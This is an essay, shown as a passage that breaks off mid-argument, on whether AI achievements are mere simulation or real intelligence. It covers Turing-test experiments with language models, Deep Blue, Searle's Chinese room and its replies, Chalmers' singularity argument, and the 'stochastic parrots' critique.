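# Mere Simulation or Real Threshold: How Advances in AI Have Been Dismissed and Recognised

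## Two disputes: is it real intelligence, and does it arrive suddenly?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Whenever a machine succeeds at such a task, commentators disagree about what this means. Some make the simulation dismissal, saying that the machine only imitates the ability and so does not have it. Others say that the machine has crossed a threshold and now differs in kind from earlier machines. A second dispute, which many people confuse with the first, is about whether AI abilities arrive in sudden jumps or gradually. Both disputes are almost as old as the field. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a simulated mind is not a mind, and commentators raised both disputes when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion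 in 1997.

### Three questions behind the two disputes

The simplest question, about performance, is whether the system can do the task, how often, and under what conditions. Anyone with a fair test can answer it. The question of understanding is whether doing the task amounts to intelligence. This is harder to settle, since people who agree on every test score can still disagree about it. The question of pace is whether the ability came in a jump, well above what the earlier trend in some stated measure would predict, and whether large consequences followed. Answering it requires measurements over time, so a single impressive demonstration is not enough.

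Commentators often treat an answer about understanding as if it were an answer about pace. Calling a system a mere simulation sounds reassuring, and calling it a mind sounds like an alarm. Yet the answers combine freely:

| | Progress is gradual | A sudden leap brings large consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has real intelligence** | Machines already think, and do it a little better each year | A thinking machine appears and soon transforms the world |
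| **The system only simulates intelligence** | Useful software keeps improving, and nobody should call it a mind | A mindless system abruptly gains dangerous abilities |

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, a critical essay from before the age of language models, quotes people on both sides of the dispute over whether AI is real intelligence. The computer scientist Raj Reddy wrote in 1996 that AI had made "steady progress" since its beginnings. He borrowed a definition from Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, that an act is intelligent if people would call it intelligent in a human being. By that definition, a good chess program was already intelligent. The computing pioneer Maurice Wilkes thought in 1992 that AI research had produced valuable software but no tangible progress towards machine intelligence.

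The Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Douglas Hofstadter* reproduces a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten about a mindless but dangerous system. It imagines a future system, GPT-X, whose deeds resemble those of Alexander the Great and Caesar. Alien archaeologists arrive millennia later and conclude that GPT-X only matched patterns in its training data and never showed true intelligence. The blogger's answer is "So . . . what?", because the archaeologists' verdict doesn't change what GPT-X did. The passage also describes recent decades as a series of surprises at how much AI can do without general intelligence. The remaining combination, a thinking machine that arrives abruptly and changes everything, is the usual plot of films about AI.

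The two questions meet when someone argues that a task requires real understanding, so no mere simulation will ever manage it. This turns a view about understanding into a forecast about performance, which events can refute. The most famous forecast of this kind concerned chess. Three decades earlier, a forecast about conversation had been that machines would manage it.

### Turing's two forecasts

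In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought that looking up the common meaning of "think" would reduce the matter to an opinion poll, which he called absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, and she tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

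Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. By the end of the century, he thought, people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70% were part of a prediction, not the criterion for passing, which was that the machine should do as well as the man.

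The forecast about the game came true about 25 years late. The best evidence is an experiment with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported it as a preprint, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the peer-reviewed journal version, which adds a longer replication. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

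Three of the machines, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, were large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that works by fixed rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two sets of instructions. A minimal version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. A longer "persona" version told it to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

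Jones and Bergen report how often interrogators took the machine for the person. One hundred per cent minus that figure is the interrogators' accuracy, which is the quantity in Turing's forecast:

| Machine witness | Accuracy, undergraduates | Accuracy, online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 72% | 58% |
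| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 83% | 75% |

With the persona, both models beat Turing's 70% line easily. Across the two groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, so they did worse than chance. The table also shows how lenient the 70% line was, since ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, missed it by only three points among the online workers. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, under which a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were attentive enough to detect a weak program.

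Five minutes is short, so the researchers ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Nobody has yet shown how the models would do in games lasting several hours, or against expert interrogators who stand to win money.

Earlier results help to date the change. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used an easier version with one witness at a time. Participants judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. *Who are you?* describes a much larger game, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot and identified bots correctly only 60% of the time. In three-party tests of older language models, interrogators identified the machine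 more than 90% of the time. The fall from 90% does not by itself show a discontinuity in the models, because the instructions changed too. In the 2025 experiment, the persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's success, from 36% to 73%. Turing also underestimated the size of the machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and even at one binary digit each they would fill 405 times the storage he allowed.

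Critics object to the persona. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* stresses that the instructions called for typing errors and weak mathematics, and concludes that the test measures imitation rather than intelligence. The complaint has some merit, since only about 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators most often justified their verdicts by the witness's style of writing, and a lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Bergen himself accepts, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

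But feigned weakness was part of the game from the start. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is off by a hundred. Jones and Bergen give a stronger reply, that in a three-party game a machine must seem more human than a real person answering at the same time, and typing errors alone will not achieve that. ELIZA never came close to seeming more human than the person. Jones and Bergen concede that the human witnesses might have caught up if they had also been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

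The forecast about words has fared worse. The New Atlantis essay argues that usage had moved the other way, since people who say that a computer "wants" something know they are speaking figuratively. It also accuses Turing of contradicting himself by refusing to consult common usage and then appealing to it. That charge is weak, because predicting that people will change how they talk is different from offering their talk as proof. Much of the essay's case rested on the claim that no program could pass the test, which no longer holds. The essay also argues that we accept other people as thinking beings on sight, before they have answered any question, and no test result could affect that argument.

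Some prominent doubters have changed their views. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote a program in the 1960s that strung random words into grammatical sentences. He judged that its words meant nothing because they tracked nothing in the world. In Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he says that systems such as ChatGPT now use words so consistently that he has to grant them meaning, and therefore ideas and some thinking. He calls this a slippery slope and admits that nobody knows how far down it we are. He says this while also recalling a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (n = 1 gives 4). He also describes the view that such systems only manipulate symbols, and rejects it. Anyone who says today that machines think should therefore still expect disagreement, and better scores will not necessarily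 end it, because a person can accept every result in the table above and still reserve the word "thinking" for something else.

### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

Two habits of judgement push verdicts on AI in opposite directions. One is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb the solutions AI researchers find, leaving the researchers with only the failures. The best-known version, that AI is whatever nobody has done yet, comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. The roboticist Rodney Brooks identified a likely cause in 2002: once people understand how a system works, they call it "just computation". If so, people might count a success as intelligence for longer when nobody can explain it.

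Taken literally, Tesler's phrase makes machine intelligence impossible by definition. But people can still reasonably change their minds about a task. They may have believed it needed general intelligence because only humans did it, and humans used general intelligence to do it. When a machine does it another way, they learn something about the task. Simon's definition avoids the AI effect, but the New Atlantis essay points out that it makes any tool that performs a moderately complex function count as intelligent.

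The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding into a program that produces human-like text. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built ELIZA in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program asked whether he had. Users confided in it anyway, and Weizenbaum later wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Douglas Hofstadter's example of the effect is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

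It is unclear how strong the effect is. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, noticed that many users avoided questions that would have confused the program, as if to protect what they knew was an illusion. In the Turing-test experiment, interrogators picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of its five-minute games, but many of them explained that it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were judging it by how they expected modern chatbots to behave, and their mistake about who was typing did not involve believing that ELIZA understood anything.

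In the AI effect, people deny a machine credit because it succeeded, while in the ELIZA effect they give it credit because its output sounds like a person. Accusing an opponent of either is a guess about how they came to a belief, and the belief may still be right.

### Imitation diamonds and synthetic diamonds

The word "artificial" is ambiguous, as the philosopher John Haugeland showed in 1985 by comparing imitation and synthetic diamonds. An imitation diamond is glass or another stone that looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a factory but is a real diamond, because it consists of carbon atoms in the same crystal arrangement as a mined one. Artificial intelligence could be artificial in either sense, so the fact that people made it doesn't settle whether it is real intelligence.

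To dismiss a machine's intelligence as mere simulation is to claim that the machine is like a glass imitation of a diamond. Searle's argument is of this kind, as is his remark that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Functionalists, who hold that a system has a mental ability if it works in the right way, whatever it is made of, reply that a suitable program would be like a real diamond made in a factory. A laboratory can tell diamond from glass because everyone agrees that the arrangement of the carbon is what counts, but there is no agreed equivalent for minds. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point in their AI textbook by noting that, in ordinary English, aeroplanes fly but submarines do not swim. They see no convention that decides whether thinking is like flying or like swimming.

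The comparison also explains why AI can perform well and have consequences whether or not its intelligence is real. A glazier can cut a pane with an imitation stone that is hard enough, even though a jeweller would care what the stone is made of.

### Chess and the single turning point

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that there might be chess programs that could beat everyone, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and might say they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Davis quotes this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, although it did not have general intelligence.

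The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) describes how it worked. For each legal move Deep Blue considered the opponent's possible replies, then its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It scored the positions at the end of each line with a fast formula and played the move that led to the best score. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, against a few dozen before each decision for Kasparov. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six steps ahead means roughly 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, positions, which is between five and six seconds' work at that speed. (Real programs save time by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice.)

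Many observers concluded that Deep Blue was only brute force, and they were largely right that it lacked understanding. Davis, writing after Kasparov won an earlier match, notes that the program could not learn, explain what checkmate is, or say whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter's later response, "so what?", which he gave because the machine's victory explained nothing about how people play. That is a fair complaint from someone who studies the human mind.

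The word "only" makes the verdict wrong. The moves were as good as they looked, and Kasparov lost to them. Hofstadter had made a definite forecast that chess at this level needed general intelligence, and it failed. Davis tried to defend the idea behind the forecast. He argued that Kasparov had won the earlier match by stepping back from the game and finding the program's weaknesses, which is the ability Hofstadter prized. About a year later, Kasparov's defeat undercut that evidence. Davis had allowed for this, saying that a reasoner who can abstract would remain far more creative and adaptable whatever happened in chess. That may be true, but the claim now needed support from outside chess.

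Chess programs had been improving for a long time before 1997, which the public remembers as the moment when machines overtook people. Simon, whom Reddy quoted in 1996, had already ranked a chess computer above all but about 200 people in the world. Davis expected that a little more speed, some tuning and one or two better search methods would be enough to pass the rest.

The search method itself favours gradual gains. Each further step of search multiplies the number of positions by about 35, so without shortcuts a computer twice as fast sees only about a fifth of a step further. The turning point comes from how a match converts strength into a result. On the standard Elo scale, a chess player rated D points above an opponent can expect a share of the match points equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). If a program starts 200 points below the champion and gains 50 points a year, its expected share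 is 24% at first, 50% after four years and 76% after eight. The program improves at a steady rate throughout, but it starts to win matches from about the fourth year, and newspapers report who won.

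## Searle's argument that a simulated mind is not a mind

People who dismissed Deep Blue as brute force accepted that its moves were good but denied that it understood chess. The best-known argument for separating performance from understanding was already seventeen years old. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined a man who gives perfect written answers in Chinese without knowing a word of the language. Later in the article, he argued more briefly that since a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, we should not expect a simulated mind to understand anything. The two arguments rest on different premises and have different weaknesses, though readers often treat them as one.

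### The Chinese room

Searle began by separating two views of what computers can tell us about the mind. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state hypotheses precisely and test them. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program really has a mind, and the program explains how human minds work. Searle had no objection to weak AI. (Many writers now use "strong AI" for any machine with human-level abilities, which is not what he meant.)

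His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this infer that he didn't eat the hamburger. Schank's program could draw the same conclusion because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that the program literally understood the story.

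To test the claim, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He is locked in a room, and people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. They also give him rules, in English, for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English. To them, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

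Searle argued that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks when he handles the Chinese, so it does not understand Chinese either. He meant that it understands none at all, whereas he partly understood German. In his view, the computer lacks intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way a mental state is about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. He summarised this by saying that the computer has syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols, but no semantics, because its symbols do not stand for anything.

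The argument can be set out like this:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out, by hand, any program that a computer uses to answer questions in Chinese.
2. The person would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. If carrying out a program were enough by itself for understanding, the person would understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, carrying out a program is not enough by itself for understanding.

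Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as machines that think. In his paper's abstract, he adds the premise that certain brain processes produce intentionality, and infers that any other mechanism that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He thought Martians made of different stuff might have such powers, and called this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because chemists can test for photosynthesis by looking for sugar, but Searle named no product that would reveal understanding in a Martian. Good answers would not be enough, because the man in the room gives them without understanding Chinese.

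### Four replies

Searle presented the argument to AI researchers before he published it. In the article, he answered six of their replies and labelled each with the places where he had heard it. Four of the replies have shaped the later debate.

Supporters of the systems reply, from Berkeley, reject premise 3. They say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, without the room. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese, so Searle saw nothing left over that could understand it. Searle also objected that if an input, a program and an output were enough for understanding, people would have to say that the stomach understands things,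 because at some level of description it processes information too.

Searle's answer has a gap, because a person can contain something without sharing its abilities. A man who had memorised a chess program in a numerical code could run it in his head and beat strong players while believing that he was doing sums. He would not know how to play chess, yet something in the arrangement would be playing well. The stomach is also a poor parallel because, unlike the system, it doesn't answer questions. These objections don't prove that the system understands Chinese, and Searle was right that his critics had given little independent reason to think it does. But to block his argument, they need only show that the man's ignorance leaves the matter open.

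LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing-test experiment, needs roughly two arithmetic steps per parameter for each word or piece of a word it produces, or about 810 billion steps. A man doing one step a second without rest would need almost 26,000 years to produce the first word. Searle could fairly reply that speed makes no difference in principle. But his argument relies on readers' confidence that nothing in the room understands, and that confidence comes from picturing a man with a rule book, which is nothing like this process.

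The robot reply, which came from Yale, says that if the computer were put inside a robot, with a camera to see with and limbs to act with, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle first answered that this reply already gives up strong AI, because it adds causal contact with the world to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he hands out move the arms and legs, but he knows none of this and goes on matching shapes. His first point is sound and defeats strong AI as he defined it, but it does not show that the robot fails to understand. To show that, he has to rely again on the ignorance of the man inside, and a defender of the systems reply will object as before.

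Researchers at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. They argued that denying that the program understands the story would mean denying that she does. Searle found this reply odd, because the appeal of strong AI had been that it could explain the mind without studying the brain. He answered by imagining a man who operates a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells. The man looks up in a rule book which valves to open and shut, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the firings, and understanding depends on what the brain's physical properties cause.

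The brain simulation reply is the strongest challenge to Searle. The plumbing matches the speaker's brain step for step, so anything she has that it lacks cannot affect what she says, even about her own understanding. Searle accepted this consequence, but David Chalmers, a philosopher of consciousness, rejects it. He holds that a system that duplicates a person's internal computational structure as well as her outputs will also duplicate the important inner aspects of her mind.

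The other-minds reply, also from Yale, is that we know other people understand things only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves the same way, we must accept that it understands too. Searle answered that his question was what people have when they have mental states, not how anyone knows they have them. He meant the Chinese room to show that mental states cannot be just a program and its output. The New Atlantis essay avoids the question of behaviour by using membership of the human species to decide whether someone thinks. That rule works for people, but it can't be used to decide whether a computer thinks, or whether Martians do, which Searle accepted was possible.

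Searle gave more weight to behaviour than this exchange suggests. When researchers combined several replies and described a robot with a simulated brain that acted just like a person, he agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to it. He would stop doing so if he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. This resembles the AI effect, except that Searle has an argument for changing his judgement. Readers who reject that argument lose his reason for denying that the robot has intentionality.

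### The fire and the rainstorm

Near the end of the article, Searle asked why so many people had believed in strong AI. He thought the idea should have looked suspicious from the start, because computers can simulate almost anything. Nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone, or simulated lactation to produce milk. Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He said that people who expect this confuse simulation with duplication.

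As an argument, the passage comes to this:

1. Simulating a process on a computer does not make the process happen.
2. A program that answers questions as a person would is a simulation of understanding.
3. Therefore, running such a program does not make understanding happen.

The systems and robot replies do not apply to this argument, because it does not rely on the Chinese room. It depends entirely on premise 1. The examples of fires, storms and lactation support that premise, but the conclusion follows only if the premise holds for every process, or at least for understanding. A single exception would show that the premise needs restricting.

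Philosophers who disagreed with Searle about minds had already accepted that a simulated storm is not a storm. Two years before Searle's paper, Dennett (1978) discussed a simulated hurricane in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*. A meteorologist's program takes in descriptions of weather conditions and produces descriptions of what the hurricane will do. Anyone who expected to get wet from it would make the same mistake as someone "cowering before the word 'lion'". Dennett then imagined a similar program for pain. The user types that an anvil falls two feet onto S's left foot, and the computer types back that S hops about on his right foot, screaming. A sceptic objects that this leaves out the pain, so the programmer adds nerve activity, then a sentence reporting a pain in the left foot, then details of how it throbs and stabs. None of this will ever satisfy the sceptic, because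 every addition is another description.

But computers can do more than describe. Dennett's example was Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that recognised simple objects through a television camera and pushed real blocks around in response to typed commands. He suggested that an engineer could similarly use the pain program's descriptions to control a robot that trembles, whimpers and ducks. Whether that robot would be in pain is a hard question, and the remark about hurricanes doesn't answer it, because the robot produces behaviour rather than descriptions.

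### What survives simulation

Some processes do happen when a computer simulates them. In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, Hofstadter (1981) has three students argue about this. Chris, a physics student, says that physicists simulate atoms and galaxies without mistaking the results for the real thing. Sandy, a philosophy student, asks whether a computer's calculations are then fake too. Pat, a biology student, admits that they are "not exactly fake", since the answers are right, but insists that a cash register understands nothing when its gears turn. Sandy replies that the word "calculation" never implied understanding. If calculating required feeling like a schoolchild doing sums, Sandy argues, a program would also have to get careless, write illegibly and doodle in the margin.

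A simulated calculation produces a real sum, which a shopkeeper can use to give change. This is a counterexample to premise 1. It also suggests sorting cases by what people want from the process. A computer can deliver a number, a move or a sentence, because these are information, but not water or milk.

| Process | What people want from it | Does a simulation deliver it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rainstorm | Water | No, only a description of rain |
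| Lactation | Milk | No |
| Addition | The correct sum | Yes |
| Choosing a chess move | A good move | Yes |
| Understanding a story | Correct answers about it | Yes, if the program is good enough |
| Understanding a story | A grasp of what the words mean | Disputed |

Dennett and Hofstadter both argued that thinking is like addition, in that simulating it produces the real thing. Dennett, whose essay also appears in his book *Brainstorms*, noted that synthetic urea is real urea while synthetic rubber is not rubber, a contrast much like Haugeland's between synthetic and imitation diamonds. He called intelligence a "purely functional notion", like respiration, so artificial intelligence that worked as well as ours would be as genuine as artificial respiration. He was less sure about pain, because our idea of it is tied to soft flesh, the struggle to survive and what we owe to one another.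 It may be like our idea of Château Latour, a wine that has to come from a particular place, no matter how perfect a chemist's copy is. Someone can therefore believe that a computer could be intelligent and still doubt that it could suffer.

Hofstadter's reason is that thinking already happens in several billion physically different brains. Sandy says the pattern must be what they share, so the same pattern in a new medium would be thinking too. The evidence is weaker than she makes it sound, because all those brains are made of the same kinds of living cell, and nobody has checked whether the cells matter. Pat asks how anyone could tell whether a computer had the same pattern. Sandy answers that the Turing test would reveal it, and Chris objects that the test measures only outward behaviour.

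Searle agreed that this was the crux. In The New York Review of Books, he attributed to Hofstadter and Dennett the thesis that the mind is an "abstract sort of thing" that merely happens to reside in brains. He thought the mind was biological, like lactation. In the 1980 article he also addressed the example of arithmetic, arguing that a computer that prints "4" when someone types in "2 plus 2 equals" has no idea that the symbol means four. His desk adding machine, he wrote, has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". His position is consistent, but he concedes that the machine's capacity to calculate is real.

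So the comparison with a rainstorm cannot settle the argument, because it convinces only people who already think that minds are like weather. The opposite comparison, with arithmetic, does not settle it either. Conscious Entities (2014), a blog about the philosophy of mind, accepts the general rule that simulation works for abstract things and not for physical ones, but objects that we do not know which kind of thing consciousness is. We do know that the ability to produce answers is abstract, because answers are information.

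### What follows for forecasts

Searle supposes from the start that the answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's. His argument therefore limits only what a computer understands, and cannot imply that its answers will be worse than a person's. For the same reason, no improvement in computers could refute him.

Chalmers (2010) used this to defend a forecast in *The Singularity*, which examined the idea that machines will design better machines until they far surpass people. He defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after that, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. By "before long" he meant within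 centuries, and by "soon after", within decades. Rationally Speaking (2009), a blog on philosophy and science, had complained about a talk in which he presented these steps and refused to define the terms. The published definitions still rely on the word "intelligent", and a follower of Searle can object that no program will ever be intelligent.

Chalmers dealt with the objection by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is measured entirely by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or would produce. He wrote that if machines produce outputs that look superintelligent, they will transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

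Chalmers also divided critics of AI into two groups. In the first, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem in logic that no machine can match the human mind, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer can reproduce what people do when they think. These are claims about performance, so a good enough machine could refute them. In the second, Searle and the philosopher Ned Block allowed that a machine might reproduce all our behaviour and still lack a mind. Defining intelligence by behaviour removes only this second objection. The forecast could still fail because the engineering is too hard or because no single scale of intelligence exists, and Chalmers admitted that he was assuming such a scale. He wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

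### Borrowing the conclusion to deny an ability

Many people have nevertheless used Searle's conclusion to dispute claims about what machines will do. They reason that computers cannot do some task because it requires understanding, which computers lack. The claim that the task requires understanding needs separate evidence, which Searle does not supply. His thought experiment supposes that the man in the room can answer questions about a story without understanding, although people ordinarily need understanding to do so. Anyone who cites Searle to show that computers do not understand, and then insists that the task requires understanding, has to reject that supposition.

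Searle came close to making this inference himself. In his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns that very capable machines could destroy humanity, he argued that people need not fear computers rising up to kill them, because computers have no real motives. By his own earlier reasoning, a computer without motives could still behave exactly as if it had them, and the danger depends on the behaviour. Hofstadter's Chris mixes up the same two claims in a milder way. He first says that no computer will ever write a novel like Proust's, then argues that simulated thought is not the real thing. Even if he is right about simulated thought, it does not follow that a computer could never write such a novel. Critics of language models have also inferred "it cannot reason" from "it only predicts words".

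Other recent writers keep to the question Searle addressed. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI*, Reichert argues that the rainstorm example does not prove that computers could never be conscious. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Harnad asks a chatbot about "No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious", an essay Ted Chiang published in The Atlantic in June 2026. According to the chatbot, which may have the details wrong, Chiang argues that fluent conversation is no evidence of feeling and that people confuse a simulation with the thing simulated. Someone could accept both claims and still expect the same systems to take over most office work.

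### Whether understanding makes a machine more reliable

A critic who says that a machine "doesn't understand" may be making a practical point that doesn't depend on Searle's argument. People who understand a subject can usually cope when the situation changes, while people who have memorised the answers get stuck. If machines are like the memorisers, they will do well on familiar tests and fail in new situations, where failure may do the most harm.

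Dennett's hurricane example is the best support for this view. A simulation has to predict what a storm will do under many different conditions. He argued that the only way to get so many predictions reliably right is to derive them from general laws, so the programmer needs a good theory of hurricanes. A list of past storms would be useless for a storm unlike any of them. Similarly, a program with background knowledge only about restaurants would probably fail on a story about a dentist.

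The same reasoning counts in favour of machines that do cope with new questions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but even a tiny fraction of them is far more than any computer could store answers for. A program that reliably answers questions nobody has asked before must be working the answers out by some general method, which might be sound or might be a shortcut that happens to succeed on the questions people have tried.

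Suppose, for example, that a system answers 95% of familiar questions correctly and 60% of unfamiliar ones. On a test where 5% of the questions are unfamiliar, it will score about 93%. In a job where 40% are unfamiliar, it will get 81% right, so its error rate will be nearly three times as high as on the test. An employer who had seen only the test score would have good reason to listen to the critic.

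Mistakes alone don't prove that a system lacks understanding. Hofstadter's Sandy points out that a weather program can run flawlessly on correct data and still forecast wrongly, because the weather is too complicated for its model. A farmer looking at the clouds has the same trouble. A fairer test is to change the setting, the wording or the order of events and see whether the machine's results fall further than those of people who know the subject. The man in Searle's room would pass this test, because Searle supposed that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The critic who worries about reliability must therefore mean something different by "understanding" than Searle does, and an experiment can show whether a given machine has that kind of understanding.

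## Language models described as imitation, from 2021 to the present

In Searle's room, somebody else had written the rules. A large language model acquires its own by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Critics therefore asked whether a system that learns only from text could ever learn what the text is about. The best-known answer comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using statistics about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". (A stochastic process is one that involves chance.)

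Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) is about matters other than whether language models understand, such as the cost of training large models, the prejudices in web text, and the harm that follows when readers take fluent output for something a person meant. One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. Such warnings apply whether or not the software understands anything.

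The phrase "stochastic parrot" combines two claims. The first is that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone. The second is that a model's output consists of pieces of training text joined in likely ways. These claims need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. The man in Searle's room might produce answers that nobody had written before without knowing what they meant, and a person who spoke only in quotations could mean every word.

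### The octopus test

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) had made the argument for the meaning claim a year earlier, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use the expressions. They wrote this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where understanding an expression e means recovering the intent i. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an intent about a real window. Training text contains only the expressions, so they argued that a system has nothing from which to learn the pairs.

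Bender and Koller illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself. While they chat about daily life, A may notice nothing. Then she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he says that. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller held that the octopus could not help her. They typed her plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're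 not going to get away with this!"

Unlike Searle, they made a prediction about performance, that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They also cited evidence from children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and American babies pick up Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. This is good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about what other learners could extract from more text, since children hear far fewer words than a language model is trained on.

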